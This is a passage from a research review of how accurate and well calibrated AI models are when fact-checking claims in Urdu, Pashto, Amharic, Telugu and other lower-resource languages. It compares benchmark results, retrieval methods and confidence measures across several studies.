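| All eight | 67% | 58% | 46% | 30% |

The models gave a definite verdict less than half as often in Hindi as in English, but the verdicts they did give were nearly as reliable. Selective accuracy, which counts only definite verdicts, was significantly lower in Portuguese and Hindi than in English, though by 4.3% at most.

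One encouraging explanation is that the models held back on the Hindi claims they would have got wrong. The certainty rate can't confirm this, because we don't know how the models would have done on the claims they didn't decide. Besides doubt, "Other" included irrelevant or nonsensical replies and replies that the model could not view the photo or video in question. Mistral-7B, one of the smallest models, gave a verdict in Hindi about as rarely as GPT-4, and it seems more likely that Mistral-7B failed to produce usable answers than that it was being cautious. The four sets also contain different claims, and if more of the Hindi ones were about images, that alone would lower certainty.

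The remaining 1,573 claims are in 43 languages, about 37 per language on average. Even if a model gave a definite verdict on all 37, an accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The study therefore supports conclusions about Hindi but not about each of the languages with few claims.

### Claims from the Global South and recent claims

Qazi and colleagues also tested models on 1,000 claims about the Global North and 1,000 about the Global South, half of them true in each group. GPT-4o gave a definite verdict on 509 of the northern claims and 224 of the southern ones. The counts were 781 and 636 for o1-preview, and 958 and 872 for Llama-2 7B.

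Selective accuracy was between 6.2% and 12.1% lower on southern claims for five models, including o1-preview and all three sizes of Llama-2. GPT-4o's was 3.9% lower, which could be chance. The combination of selective accuracy and how often a model gives a verdict matters most to users. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 withheld so many verdicts on southern claims that they gave fewer wrong ones there than on northern claims. The two smaller Llama-2 models kept answering and gave more wrong verdicts on southern claims. An assistant built on either of them would have misled people more often about Pakistan or Ethiopia than about Britain, while sounding just as sure.

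Region and language overlap here, so the comparison can't separate the effects of unfamiliar events from those of an unfamiliar language. Annotators assigned a claim to the South if it named a place there or, failing that, if its content clearly related to the southern country where the fact-checker worked.

The age of a claim matters too, because a viral rumour is usually newer than the model's training text. Qazi and colleagues compared 2,112 claims from after November 2023, later than the training data of every model they tested, with 2,424 claims from before September 2021. Using only the fact-checker prompt, they found lower selective accuracy on the newer claims. The smaller models also gave a verdict less often on these claims and so made fewer outright errors, but the larger models made more errors. The larger models had been better at withholding a verdict on claims from the Global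 South, so a model that does this for distant places evidently may not do it for recent events.

### Is this a Dunning-Kruger effect?

Qazi and colleagues compare their results with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability and skilled people underestimate theirs. They treat selective accuracy as a model's actual ability and certainty rate as its perceived ability. By that standard, Llama-2 7B is overconfident because its certainty rate exceeds its accuracy, and GPT-4o is underconfident because its certainty rate is about 40% while its accuracy is up to 89%.

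The claim about GPT-4o doesn't follow. The invented Urdu assistant that stated either 90% or 50% confidence was perfectly calibrated. Yet with a threshold of 80%, it had a certainty rate of 40% and a selective accuracy of 90%, both almost the same as GPT-4o's. A low certainty rate shows only that a model needs high confidence before it gives a definite verdict, or that many of the claims are hard for it.

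The claim about small models is better supported. A definite verdict such as "this is false" implies confidence close to 100%, so a model that gets four in ten of these verdicts wrong is overconfident in them. By the same reasoning, GPT-4o is somewhat overconfident too, since at least 11% of its definite verdicts were wrong.

The certainty rate also depends heavily on the prompt. Mistral-7B gave a definite verdict on 40% to 67% of claims with the everyday prompts, but on 98% when told to give one only if absolutely certain. It probably followed the required answer format but not the instruction to be cautious. GPT-3.5's rate fell from 61% with "Is this true or false?" to 37% with the same instruction. Mistral-7B's result suggests that certainty rates don't measure internal confidence, since a request for caution should not have raised them.

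Qazi and colleagues chose this measure because models' self-reported confidence is poorly calibrated and token probabilities work badly for free text. Both points are fair, but stated confidence is still worth recording because users of a verification assistant need to know that it is poorly calibrated.

Something like the Dunning-Kruger pattern appears in medicine when models give their confidence as a percentage. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* compared 12 models and found that the more accurate ones tended to state lower confidence (a correlation of −0.40). Qwen2-7B was right on 46% of questions with an average confidence of 75.5%, while GPT-4o was right on 73.8% with an average of 63%. GPT-4 was an exception, since it was among the more accurate models but still overconfident, at 84% confidence and 66% accuracy. The models' confidence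 was also nearly useless for spotting errors, averaging 76.1% on right answers and 74.4% on wrong ones.

### Accuracy in 25 to 30 languages

Other multilingual studies report more about accuracy than about confidence. In an early one, *The perils and promises of fact-checking with large language models*, Quelle and Bovet (2024) had GPT-3 and GPT-4 write search queries, gather evidence and reach a verdict with cited sources. GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3, and evidence from a search improved the results. The 2023 preprint describes its multilingual source as fact-checks from 454 organisations in 78 languages, but a few sites with over a thousand fact-checks each supplied 73% of them. As with Qazi and colleagues' 47 languages, the total is a poor guide to how well a typical language is covered.

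Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) collected 61,514 claims in 30 languages for *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, with at least 100 claims per language. The languages include Tamil, Sinhala, Assamese and Khmer but not Urdu, Pashto or Amharic. They removed claims that depended on a photo or video, which avoids one of the problems with the certainty rate. GPT-4o was the most accurate of five models, at 73%, but declined to classify 43% of the claims. Llama 3.1 8B reached 63% and declined 10%.

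GPT-4o's 73% must refer to the claims it classified, since it can't have been right on more than 57% of the whole set. If the same holds for Llama, the two models compare like this for every 100 claims:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 15 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 33 | 10 |

Which model is the better fact-checker depends on whether a wrong verdict does more harm than no verdict. If it does, as is probably the case with a rumour about a vaccine, GPT-4o is preferable even though it gives fewer correct answers.

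Saju and colleagues found that the models did worse in under-represented languages. All five also misjudged claims worded as facts more often than claims worded as opinions. This is a problem for checking forwarded messages, because rumours such as the one about the 5,000-rupee note are worded as facts.

Accuracy drops sharply when the verdicts are finer. *When Scale Meets Diversity* (Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues, 2025) compared small models with larger ones on X-Fact, a set of 31,189 claims in 25 languages with seven labels, including "true", "partly true/misleading" and "complicated". It measured macro-F1, which averages the scores for the seven labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones. XLM-R, a model with 270 million parameters that the researchers had trained on X-Fact claims, scored 57.7%. Qwen 2.5, the best of three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, scored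 16.9%. Random guessing would score at most about 14%.

XLM-R still led in 12 languages absent from its X-Fact training, scoring 43.2% against 15.4% for the best larger model. The larger models also made poor use of evidence. After training, Qwen 2.5 did slightly better when given only the claim than when also given passages from the fact-checkers' articles. With those passages it chose the right label 39.5% of the time. A program that always answered "false" might do about as well, since 39% of the training claims are labeled "false".

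This doesn't mean that XLM-R would beat a leading assistant. It was trained on 19,000 claims from the same websites as the main test, and its score fell to 47.6% on claims from other websites. The larger models are tiny by current standards and received either a few examples or a lighter form of training. Fine distinctions are hard in English as well. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that 15 models struggled in a test of more than 6,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale, and that curated evidence can help.

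XLM-R assigns a probability to each label, so Shcharbakova and colleagues could have measured its calibration, but they scored only the labels. Ahuja and colleagues had found that the same model was less well calibrated in other languages than in English on other tasks. Its good accuracy on X-Fact doesn't guarantee that its probabilities are right.

### Script and resources

*Cross-Lingual Fact Verification* (2025), by the same group, compares individual languages using the three larger models. The group found no clear pattern between the amount of text in a language and its score, though they had expected one. After training on X-Fact, Qwen 2.5 reached about 31% macro-F1 in Polish and Indonesian, better than in German or Spanish, although the group classes Indonesian as under-represented. Script was a better predictor. Languages written in Latin letters generally scored highest, while Arabic,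 Georgian, Bengali, Gujarati, Punjabi and Marathi scored below 13% with every model.

Part of the difference came from models that didn't answer in the required form. The instructions asked for an English label, but Mistral Nemo gave no valid label for 20% of the claims in the main test, mostly because it replied in the language of the claim. Many of these cases were in Arabic and Tamil. Marking such replies wrong tests whether a model follows the format as well as whether it judges claims correctly. But invalid answers can't explain the gap in Qwen 2.5's results, since it gave only 2 across 3,826 claims and still did best in Latin script.

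Urdu and Pashto use forms of the Arabic script and Amharic has its own, so the finding is a reason for caution about all three. It is only weak evidence, because X-Fact has just two languages in Arabic script, Arabic and Persian, and script is correlated with many other factors, including which websites supplied the claims and how closely a language is related to English.

### Current chatbots

In 2026 several organisations tested current chatbots, usually with web search on. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question was neutral ("did this happen?") and the other assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). The chatbots rejected the false story about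 three-quarters of the time.

All the questions were in English, and NPR didn't record how confident the replies were. Its coders checked whether each reply challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately at some point and reached the right conclusion. A reply that met only some of these conditions counted as "muddled", and so as a failure. In one case, Meta AI repeated an invented report about Ukrainian soldiers in France and added in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. That caveat has some value for a reader who gets that far, but a three-way code doesn't measure whether the doubt in a reply matches its risk of error.

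According to The Decoder, earlier NewsGuard audits found that the share of questions ten leading chatbots left unanswered fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025, while the share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. By subtraction, the share that correctly rejected the claim rose from 51% to 65%. This suggests that the extra answers were wrong about as often as they were right, though the comparison is rough because both the chatbots and the claims had changed.

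A failure rate can also hide whether a chatbot gave a wrong answer or declined to answer. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to respond.

Comparisons between languages need the same caution. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) tested ten chatbots in seven languages and found more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English. Failure rates in Russian and Chinese exceeded 50%, but these rates count non-responses as failures. Chatbots aren't always more accurate in English. Euronews (2025) reported that the French newspaper Les Echos found Mistral's chatbot repeated false information about France and its president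 58% of the time in English and 31% in French. This agrees with Xue and colleagues' finding that models did best on local questions in the local language.

The most detailed comparison of how current chatbots perform in two languages is about American elections. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, put the same questions to six models in English and Spanish, 2,400 in all. Three-quarters were ordinary questions about how to vote in ten states, and the rest were leading questions built on false or disputed claims.

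On the ordinary questions, 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish answers. Outdated or inaccurate answers made up 12% of the English answers and 18% of the Spanish ones, and most of the remaining difference came from Spanish answers that left out something a voter needed to know. GPT-5.5 had the smallest drop from English to Spanish, from 89% to 82%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 64% to 40%. On the leading questions, the models rejected the false claims at similar rates in both languages.

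A possible reason is that the leading questions, though written separately for each state, drew on recurring false claims, such as those about noncitizen voting or voting machines. Many sources have probably debunked these, whereas the voting rules had often changed recently. A new rumour about a banknote in Pakistan is more like the changed rules, because it is recent and few sources discuss it. If so, tests on familiar falsehoods will understate the gap between languages for the claims people most need to check. The gap may also be larger in Urdu than in Spanish, which has far more text online.

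De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance. They also queried five of the six models through developer interfaces, whose answers may differ from those in the consumer apps. They did not record the models' confidence, and they put hedged answers to the ordinary questions in the same category as incomplete ones. An answer in Spanish that clearly expressed doubt could have received the same code as one that left out a deadline.

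Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, recorded errors that AI models made in English, but did not score the models or measure their confidence. It counted 39 major errors in five months of questions about fake images and false claims. Some models gave the wrong answer before Full Fact had published a fact-check and the right one days later, often citing that fact-check. Others still repeated the misinformation afterwards. The accuracy of an assistant with web search can therefore depend on whether someone has recently written about the claim where the search will find it.

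In *Beyond Benchmarks*, the fact-checking company Lenz had five leading models judge 1,000 claims that users had submitted to its platform. For each claim, the models gave a verdict on a five-point scale and a confidence. The paper mainly measures how often the models disagree. Disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong, but models can also agree on a wrong verdict, so measuring calibration also requires an independent, reliable verdict on each claim.

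## What do tests in Urdu, Pashto, Amharic and similar languages show?

Models usually make more mistakes in these languages than in English, but the gap depends heavily on the model and the evidence it gets. Urdu and Telugu have fact-checking tests, and Amharic has a test of truthfulness on general questions. No fact-checking test appears to exist for Pashto. The main tests measured accuracy but not whether a model's confidence matched it. The best evidence on calibration in Urdu, Pashto and Amharic is still the reading-comprehension results of Zhou and colleagues.

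### A thousand claims in Urdu

Ahmad and colleagues built two test sets along with their Urdu fact-checking system. UrduFactBench has 1,006 claims, of which 749 are true. UrduFactQA has 4,926 questions and tests whether a model's own answers in Urdu are correct. Both are translations of English sets. GPT-4o drafted the translations, one Urdu speaker reviewed each draft, and a second checked the result.

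Most of the claims are general statements from chatbots' answers, unlike forwarded rumours, because researchers had made the English sets to test programs that check such answers. Ahmad and colleagues also reduced four labels to two by counting partly supported claims as true and removing all claims labelled "not supported", a weaker label than "refuted". An assistant should probably have abstained on many of the removed claims, so the test can't measure whether the Urdu system abstains when it should.

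They compared three ways of finding evidence: searching only in Urdu, searching only in English through translation, and the system's fallback rule, with $\tau$ as the minimum number of Urdu snippets:

$$R(q,\tau) = \begin{cases} E_{\text{ur}} & \text{if } |E_{\text{ur}}| \ge \tau \\ E_{\text{ur}} \cup E_{\text{en}\to\text{ur}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $E_{\text{ur}}$ is the Urdu evidence for query $q$, and $E_{\text{en}\to\text{ur}}$ is the English evidence translated into Urdu. The rule depends only on the number of snippets. With a threshold of five, five Urdu pages that mention the 5,000-rupee note would prevent an English search, even if none of them discussed its withdrawal.

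Ahmad and colleagues report F1 scores separately for true and false claims. For true claims, precision is the share of "true" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of true claims that get a "true" verdict. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The results on two parts of UrduFactBench, with a threshold of five for the fallback rule, were:

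| Model and search | FacTool-QA, true claims | FacTool-QA, false claims | BingCheck, true claims | BingCheck, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Urdu | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o, fallback | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o, English | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Urdu | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fallback | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o-mini, English | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

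Searching in English gave a higher score than searching in Urdu in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was GPT-4o on the false claims in BingCheck, where F1 fell from 0.54 with Urdu to 0.50 with English. BingCheck has only 42 false claims, and GPT-4o caught about 28 of them with English evidence and 36 with Urdu evidence. Searching in English also cost about 70% more for GPT-4o. The fallback rule helped GPT-4o-mini on BingCheck but made almost no difference for GPT-4o.

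The choice of five as the threshold rests on small differences in F1. In a trial with GPT-4o-mini on 631 other claims, F1 rose from 0.56 at a threshold of one to 0.62 at five, dropped to 0.59 at seven and returned to 0.62 at nine. A drop of 0.03 on 631 claims could well be chance, though Ahmad and colleagues say it isn't noise, because more snippets can bring in irrelevant material.

### Many true claims called false

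Ahmad and colleagues used the same 631 claims to compare eight models, and GPT-4.1 did best overall. Its recall was 0.56 on true claims and 0.85 on false ones, which works out to roughly these counts:

| | Verdict "true" | Verdict "false" |
|---|---|---|
| 472 true claims | 264 | 208 |
| 159 false claims | 24 | 135 |

GPT-4.1's "true" verdicts were correct 92% of the time, but its "false" verdicts were correct only 39% of the time. A stated confidence of 80% on every verdict would have been too low for the "true" verdicts and far too high for the "false" ones.

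These percentages also depend on how many of the claims are false. If $\pi$ is the share of false claims, and $r_F$ and $r_T$ are the recall on false and true claims, the share of "false" verdicts that are right is:

$$P(\text{claim false} \mid \text{verdict "false"}) = \frac{r_F\,\pi}{r_F\,\pi + (1 - r_T)(1 - \pi)}$$

In this test, 25% of the claims were false, compared with about 59% in the set that Qazi and colleagues collected from fact-checking organisations. If GPT-4.1 had the same recall on that set, 74% of its "false" verdicts would be right instead of 39%. A developer who used UrduFactBench to set the assistant's confidence would therefore get the wrong confidence level for real rumours.

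The system must label every claim "true" or "false", which may explain some of the errors. It can't abstain when a search finds nothing that confirms a true claim. Ahmad and colleagues examined 180 errors from different versions of the system and attributed 59 to missing or inaccurate evidence, 49 to faulty reasoning and 31 to wrong or outdated facts in the model's memory. They attributed another 8 to overly strict reasoning, such as relying only on the evidence when common sense would have filled the gap.

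### Did the Urdu system beat "always true"?

Ahmad and colleagues write that every version of their system outperforms trivial baselines. But in their results, a program that always answers "true" has an F1 of 0.86 on true claims, compared with 0.79 for the best version of the system.

The program scores so well because 177 of the 233 claims in FacTool-QA are true, which makes its precision 0.76. Its recall is 1 because it never calls a true claim false, so its F1 on true claims is 0.86. Its F1 on false claims is zero, which brings its average F1 down to 0.43, compared with about 0.68 for GPT-4o with English evidence. But GPT-4o has a lower F1 than the program on true claims, and its accuracy is also lower, at about 71% compared with 76%.

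Ahmad and colleagues mistakenly repeat the figure of 0.86 as the baseline for BingCheck. The baseline should be about 0.83, because 100 of BingCheck's 142 claims are true. That is still well above the system's best score on true claims, 0.69.

The system's tendency to call true claims false also affects the results on UrduFactQA. Ahmad and colleagues had twelve models answer the questions in Urdu, then checked the answers with their own system, using GPT-4o-mini and English evidence. No model had more than 46% of its claims rated true. GPT-4o and o4-mini did best, while open models, including the Urdu model Alif, were often below 25%. On FacTool-QA, however, this version of the system correctly labelled only 58% of true claims and 78% of false ones. If its error rates were the same here, a score of 46% would mean about 67% of the claims were true. The ranking of the models is probably more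 reliable than the percentages.

Newer models do better on Urdu exam questions, though they are weaker in local subjects. The best 2026 model answers about 90% of Urdu exam questions correctly, but many models score 25 to 40 points lower on Urdu literature, the Urdu language and Islamic studies than on science subjects.

### Why fake-news detection is not verification

Urdu also has several large collections of news articles labelled real or fake. *Overview of the Shared Task on Fake News Detection in Urdu* (2022) describes a 2020 competition to classify such articles. *Unified Large Language Models for Misinformation Detection in Low-Resource Linguistic Settings* (2025) introduces a collection of 27,500 samples and uses it with XLM-R and mBERT. In *Fake News Classification in Urdu*, Ali, Pfahringer and Smith (2025) found that first training XLM-R on Urdu news improved its results on four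 public collections, but results for mBERT were mixed.

These classifiers look for patterns in the text that distinguish fake articles from real ones, and don't search for evidence. An early Urdu collection contained 500 real articles from news organisations and 400 fakes by hired writers, so a classifier could do well by learning how the hired writers wrote. It might then label a true report as fake because the wording is sensational, or accept a false one because it is written in a newspaper's sober style. If the State Bank of Pakistan did withdraw the 5,000-rupee note next year, the same WhatsApp message would become true, but the classifier would still label it as it did before.

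A classifier's probabilities can match its accuracy on articles from one collection but be misleading on other topics. Many Urdu collections leave out news about politics and religion because the subjects are delicate, according to researchers quoted in Heriot-Watt University's *New AI could stop fake news in Urdu*. Those subjects are common in the misinformation that people most need to check.

### Truthfulness in Amharic

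*Uhura* (Bayes, Azime and colleagues, 2024) tested models in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, using professional translations of two English tests. One has multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. The other, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions in its English version, on subjects such as health, law and politics, and each targets a common misconception. TruthfulQA is closer to fact-checking, though such misconceptions are usually much older than a viral rumour.

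The percentages of correct answers in English and Amharic, without worked examples in the prompt, were:

| Model | Science, English | Science, Amharic | TruthfulQA, English | TruthfulQA, Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 99.5 | 89.0 | 82.5 | 64.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.9 | 82.7 | 84.4 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 72.7 | 80.4 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4 | 94.9 | 44.8 | 81.9 | 45.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92.7 | 39.6 | 75.6 | 36.7 |

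The three best models in Amharic lost more accuracy between English and Amharic on TruthfulQA than on science. For example, o1-preview lost 17.6 points on TruthfulQA and 10.5 on science. A model can apparently understand Amharic well enough to answer school questions and still choose a popular falsehood much more often than it does in English.

The gap with English narrowed quickly. GPT-4 and o1-preview were almost equally truthful in English, but o1-preview scored 20 points higher than GPT-4 in Amharic. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap is probably smaller in current assistants than these figures suggest.

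A language's number of speakers was again a poor predictor of how well a model scored in it. On TruthfulQA, o1-preview scored 73.4% in Northern Sotho, which has 4.6 million native speakers, and 64.9% in Amharic, which has 35 million. Bayes and colleagues suggest that uneven training data and the way models split words into tokens may explain some of the differences between languages. The tests also differ slightly between languages, because translators could skip questions that didn't work in their language.

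In *Multi-Hall-SA*, Ralethe and Buys study hallucination (false content that a model makes up) in isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi (also called Northern Sotho) and Sesotho. They generated versions of government texts with errors in dates, names, numbers or places to test whether a system can detect the errors. Such errors matter in fact-checking because a single wrong date can make an otherwise accurate announcement false. But an error that researchers insert may be easier or harder to spot than one that a model makes by itself.

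### Pashto

Most tests in Pashto cover abilities an assistant needs before it can check a claim. *PashtoCorp* (2026) reports that the model Gemma-3n answered 64.6% of the Pashto questions in Belebele correctly, while Zhou and colleagues had found 48% for LLaMA3. *PsOCR* (2025) tests how well models read Pashto text in images, as they would need to do with a screenshot. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that Qehwa, a language model built by one developer for the Peshawari dialect, scored 85.3% on a custom test of 15 areas, including translation, culture and history. *Benchmarking Offensive Language Detection in Persian and Pashto* (Bokaei, Webber and Magdy, 2026) tests the detection of offensive social media posts.

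The most relevant test of assistants in Pashto used questions that refugees and asylum seekers ask about topics such as healthcare, asylum procedures and schools. Native speakers compared answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small in English with those in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish. According to Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation*, the gap in accuracy with English was largest in Pashto and Kurdish.

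In one question, someone who couldn't see a doctor because they were undocumented described chest pain, night sweats and weight loss. Gemini sometimes declined to list herbal remedies in English and warned that the symptoms were serious, but it never declined in Pashto, Arabic or Kurdish. This is a single example about medical advice, but it shows that an assistant can warn a user in English and omit the warning when the same user writes in Pashto.

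Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged the same answers. The human evaluators often chose "unsure" when they rated fairness, but the AI judge never did in 655 evaluations. It also found fewer problems, reporting 159 differences in tone and empathy compared with the humans' 241. When rating accuracy, the human evaluators could search Google but didn't always fully check names and laws, according to Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025), which contains the data. The AI judge couldn't search at all.

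### Telugu and other Indian languages

Chikkala, Vykopal and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Fact-checking in English and Telugu*, tested five open models on 5,006 claims about India. About half were true. The claims were in English, and three native speakers corrected a machine translation into Telugu. The models first judged each claim from memory. In another condition, they also received the most relevant passages, in English, from web pages that the researchers had already linked to the claim. The F1 scores, out of 100, were:

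| Model | English, from memory | Telugu, from memory | English, with web pages | Telugu, with web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.2 | 43.0 | 86.1 | 80.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.1 | 70.7 | 77.2 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 56.2 | 48.5 | 70.8 | 50.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 57.0 | 49.2 | 84.1 | 73.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 64.7 | 57.4 | 83.2 | 78.1 |

Llama-3-70B lost 37 points in Telugu when it judged from memory, but Llama-3.3-70B, a later model of the same size, lost only 4. The amount of Telugu text online hardly changed between the two releases, so one would expect a smaller difference. A result for one model therefore does little to predict the result for its next version.

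Good evidence reduced the average gap between the languages from 13 points to 8, even though the evidence was in English. But an assistant would probably face harder conditions. Nearly all the false claims came from fact-checking websites, so some of the linked pages may have stated the verdict. When the models had to rely on an automatic retrieval system, Llama-3.3-70B's score in Telugu fell to 38.9, far below its score from memory.

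The sources of the claims may also have helped the models. Almost all the true claims came from an existing collection of Indian news, and almost all the false ones came from fact-checkers. If the wording differs between the two sources, a model can partly predict the verdict from style, as the Urdu fake-news classifiers can.

In *Better To Ask in English?*, Rohera, Ginimav and colleagues (2025) found similar results across more languages. They asked models 200 questions about India, on subjects such as history, politics and economics, in English and 19 Indian languages. An AI judge scored the answers for accuracy from 1 to 5. Gemma-2-9B scored 3.69 in English and 3.54 in Telugu, while the smaller Gemma-2-2B dropped from 3.11 to 1.93.

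In one example, GPT-4o correctly named Balshastri Jambhekar as the editor of *Darpan*, the first Marathi newspaper, when asked in English. Asked in Marathi, it named someone else and gave 1941 as the paper's founding year, more than a century too late. Missing knowledge can't fully explain the error, since the model answered correctly in English.

Rohera and colleagues conclude that models consistently do better in English than in the Indian languages. Most of their comparisons show this, but GPT-4o scored slightly higher in Hindi (4.32) than in English (4.24). They also put Urdu in the lowest group, but this result may be a copying error. For the three models they report in both Urdu and Odia, all 18 scores are identical in the two languages, which is very unlikely to be chance.

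These results make it less likely that the woman in Multan would do better by asking in Urdu, though Xue and colleagues' findings in better-resourced languages had suggested she might. In the Indian test, models usually did worse in the local language, at least when they were small. But Rohera and colleagues' questions were originally in English and may have suited English better.

### Translated claims and local rumours

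The Urdu, Amharic and Telugu tests all used translations, which makes it easy to compare languages. But claims that circulated in the language itself can differ from translated ones in ways that affect both accuracy and confidence.

English searches probably did so well for Ahmad and colleagues partly because claims that began in English usually concern people and events that English websites cover. A rumour about a district official in southern Punjab may have no English coverage, and the official's name may have several spellings in Latin letters. An English search could find nothing, or someone else with a similar name. The improvement from 0.72 to 0.79 on translated claims may therefore be larger than an assistant would get on local rumours.

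A translated test can also be harder than real use. Bayes and colleagues note that their questions focus on the United States and Europe and that some were difficult to translate. An Amharic speaker would rarely ask about American law, so a low score on such questions may understate how well a model handles subjects that matter in Ethiopia. We can't tell in advance which effect is larger, though the lack of evidence seems likely to matter more for recent local news.

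Real messages also mix languages and scripts. One Telugu claim said that India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, had opened 44 bridges built by "BRO", the English abbreviation for the Border Roads Organisation. The model misread "BRO" as "brother" and replied that Singh himself, not his brother, had opened the bridges. Urdu messages often contain English abbreviations too, and many of these messages are written in Latin letters. A benchmark of carefully edited text in Urdu script leaves out most of these problems.

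Chikkala and colleagues acknowledge that their translated claims may not represent native Telugu, since translations can differ from it in formality, topics and cultural assumptions. These differences could affect their own system, one version of which used a language model to rewrite unclear claims before searching. In a manual check, the rewritten English claims were coherent, but the Telugu ones had grammatical errors. An informal Telugu message would need more correction, giving the model more opportunities to change the meaning.

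Voice notes add another source of error, because the assistant has to transcribe the speech before it can check the claim. *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto* (2026) tested seven sizes of Whisper, an open speech-recognition model, without extra training in Pashto. The models made between 90 and 297 word errors per 100 words. The number can exceed 100 because a model can insert words that nobody said. Newer assistants may do much better, but these recordings were easier than most voice notes because people were reading prepared sentences aloud. There is no test data for spontaneous speech or dialects in Pashto. If an assistant gets the name of a bank or a month wrong in the transcript, its stated confidence will apply to the altered claim, and the user may not notice the change.

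## What happens to the verdict when little evidence can be found in the language?

When an assistant finds little useful evidence, its verdicts become less accurate, but its confidence often doesn't fall accordingly. Most studies that measured this used English questions. None appears to have recorded the confidence of an assistant with web search on claims that originated in a language such as Urdu, so the size of the problem there can only be inferred.

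### Four failures

Suppose the assistant searches for evidence about the 5,000-rupee note and still gets the verdict wrong. The evidence can fail in four ways, and each should affect confidence differently:

| Failure | In the banknote example | What a calibrated assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence exists | Nobody has written about the rumour yet | Return to the confidence it had before searching, adjusted for how likely a true story would be to leave a trace |
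| The search misses the evidence | The central bank's denial is online in English, but the assistant searched only in Urdu | Keep confidence low until it has searched in other likely languages, and allow for the share of evidence its searches usually miss |
| The assistant misreads evidence in another language | It finds the English denial but takes it to be about a different note | Lower its confidence by how often it makes such mistakes in that language |
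| The evidence is false | The only Urdu pages about the note repeat the rumour | Base its confidence on how reliable and independent the pages are, however many there are |

An assistant can't tell from an empty results page whether no denial exists or its search was poor. But an empty page can still be informative, because some events would leave traces if they were real. Let $\pi$ be the share of similar rumours that are false, $m_T$ the probability of finding nothing if the claim is true, and $m_F$ the probability of finding nothing if it is false:

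$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi\, m_F}{\pi\, m_F + (1-\pi)\, m_T}$$

With invented numbers and $\pi = 0.6$, the results could be:

| Claim and search | $m_T$ | $m_F$ | Chance that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote, good search | 0.05 | 0.60 | 95% |
| Banknote, poor search | 0.50 | 0.80 | 71% |
| District official, good search | 0.80 | 0.95 | 64% |

If Pakistan were withdrawing its largest banknote, a good search would almost certainly find a report of it, so finding none is strong evidence against the rumour. Finding none is much weaker evidence if the search misses half of such reports. An assistant tuned on English news, where searches work well, would be overconfident in Urdu if it gave an empty search result the same weight.

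### Missing a fact-check that exists

Fact-checkers in one country have often already debunked a rumour that is new in another. Finding their article is a good test of retrieval because researchers know the article exists. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on 1,239 pairs of social media posts and fact-checks. It used two embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

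The better model ranked the right fact-check first for 38.8% of posts and in the top 20 for 88.5%. An assistant that read all 20 results would still have missed the right fact-check for the other 11.5%. The true figures may be somewhat better, because the collection doesn't list every fact-check that fits a post, and some results counted as wrong may have been useful.

Wrong first results often had similarity scores as high as right ones, so an assistant can't use the score as its confidence that it has found the right article. The results also over-represented famous subjects, with COVID-19 and vaccines accounting for 23% of the posts but 49.5% of the retrieved claims. A search for a rumour about Pakistani banknotes might similarly return a fact-check about Indian ones. The most common first result was a fragment of computer code from a web page rather than a claim.

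A language model can check the results before the assistant uses them, but how much this helps depends on the model. In the same test, Qwen3 8B raised the share of posts whose first match was correct to 63.1%, while Llama 3.1 8B left it at 38.9%.

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, had seven open models judge whether a fact-check was relevant to a post, using 16,000 pairs in 20 languages. The average macro-F1 was about 4.5 points lower when the post and the fact-check were in different languages. Translating the texts into English usually helped, and it most helped small models, whose average on pairs in different languages rose from 62.7% to 65.9%. In about 65% of the faulty explanations the researchers sampled, the model had mistaken a shared topic for a match.

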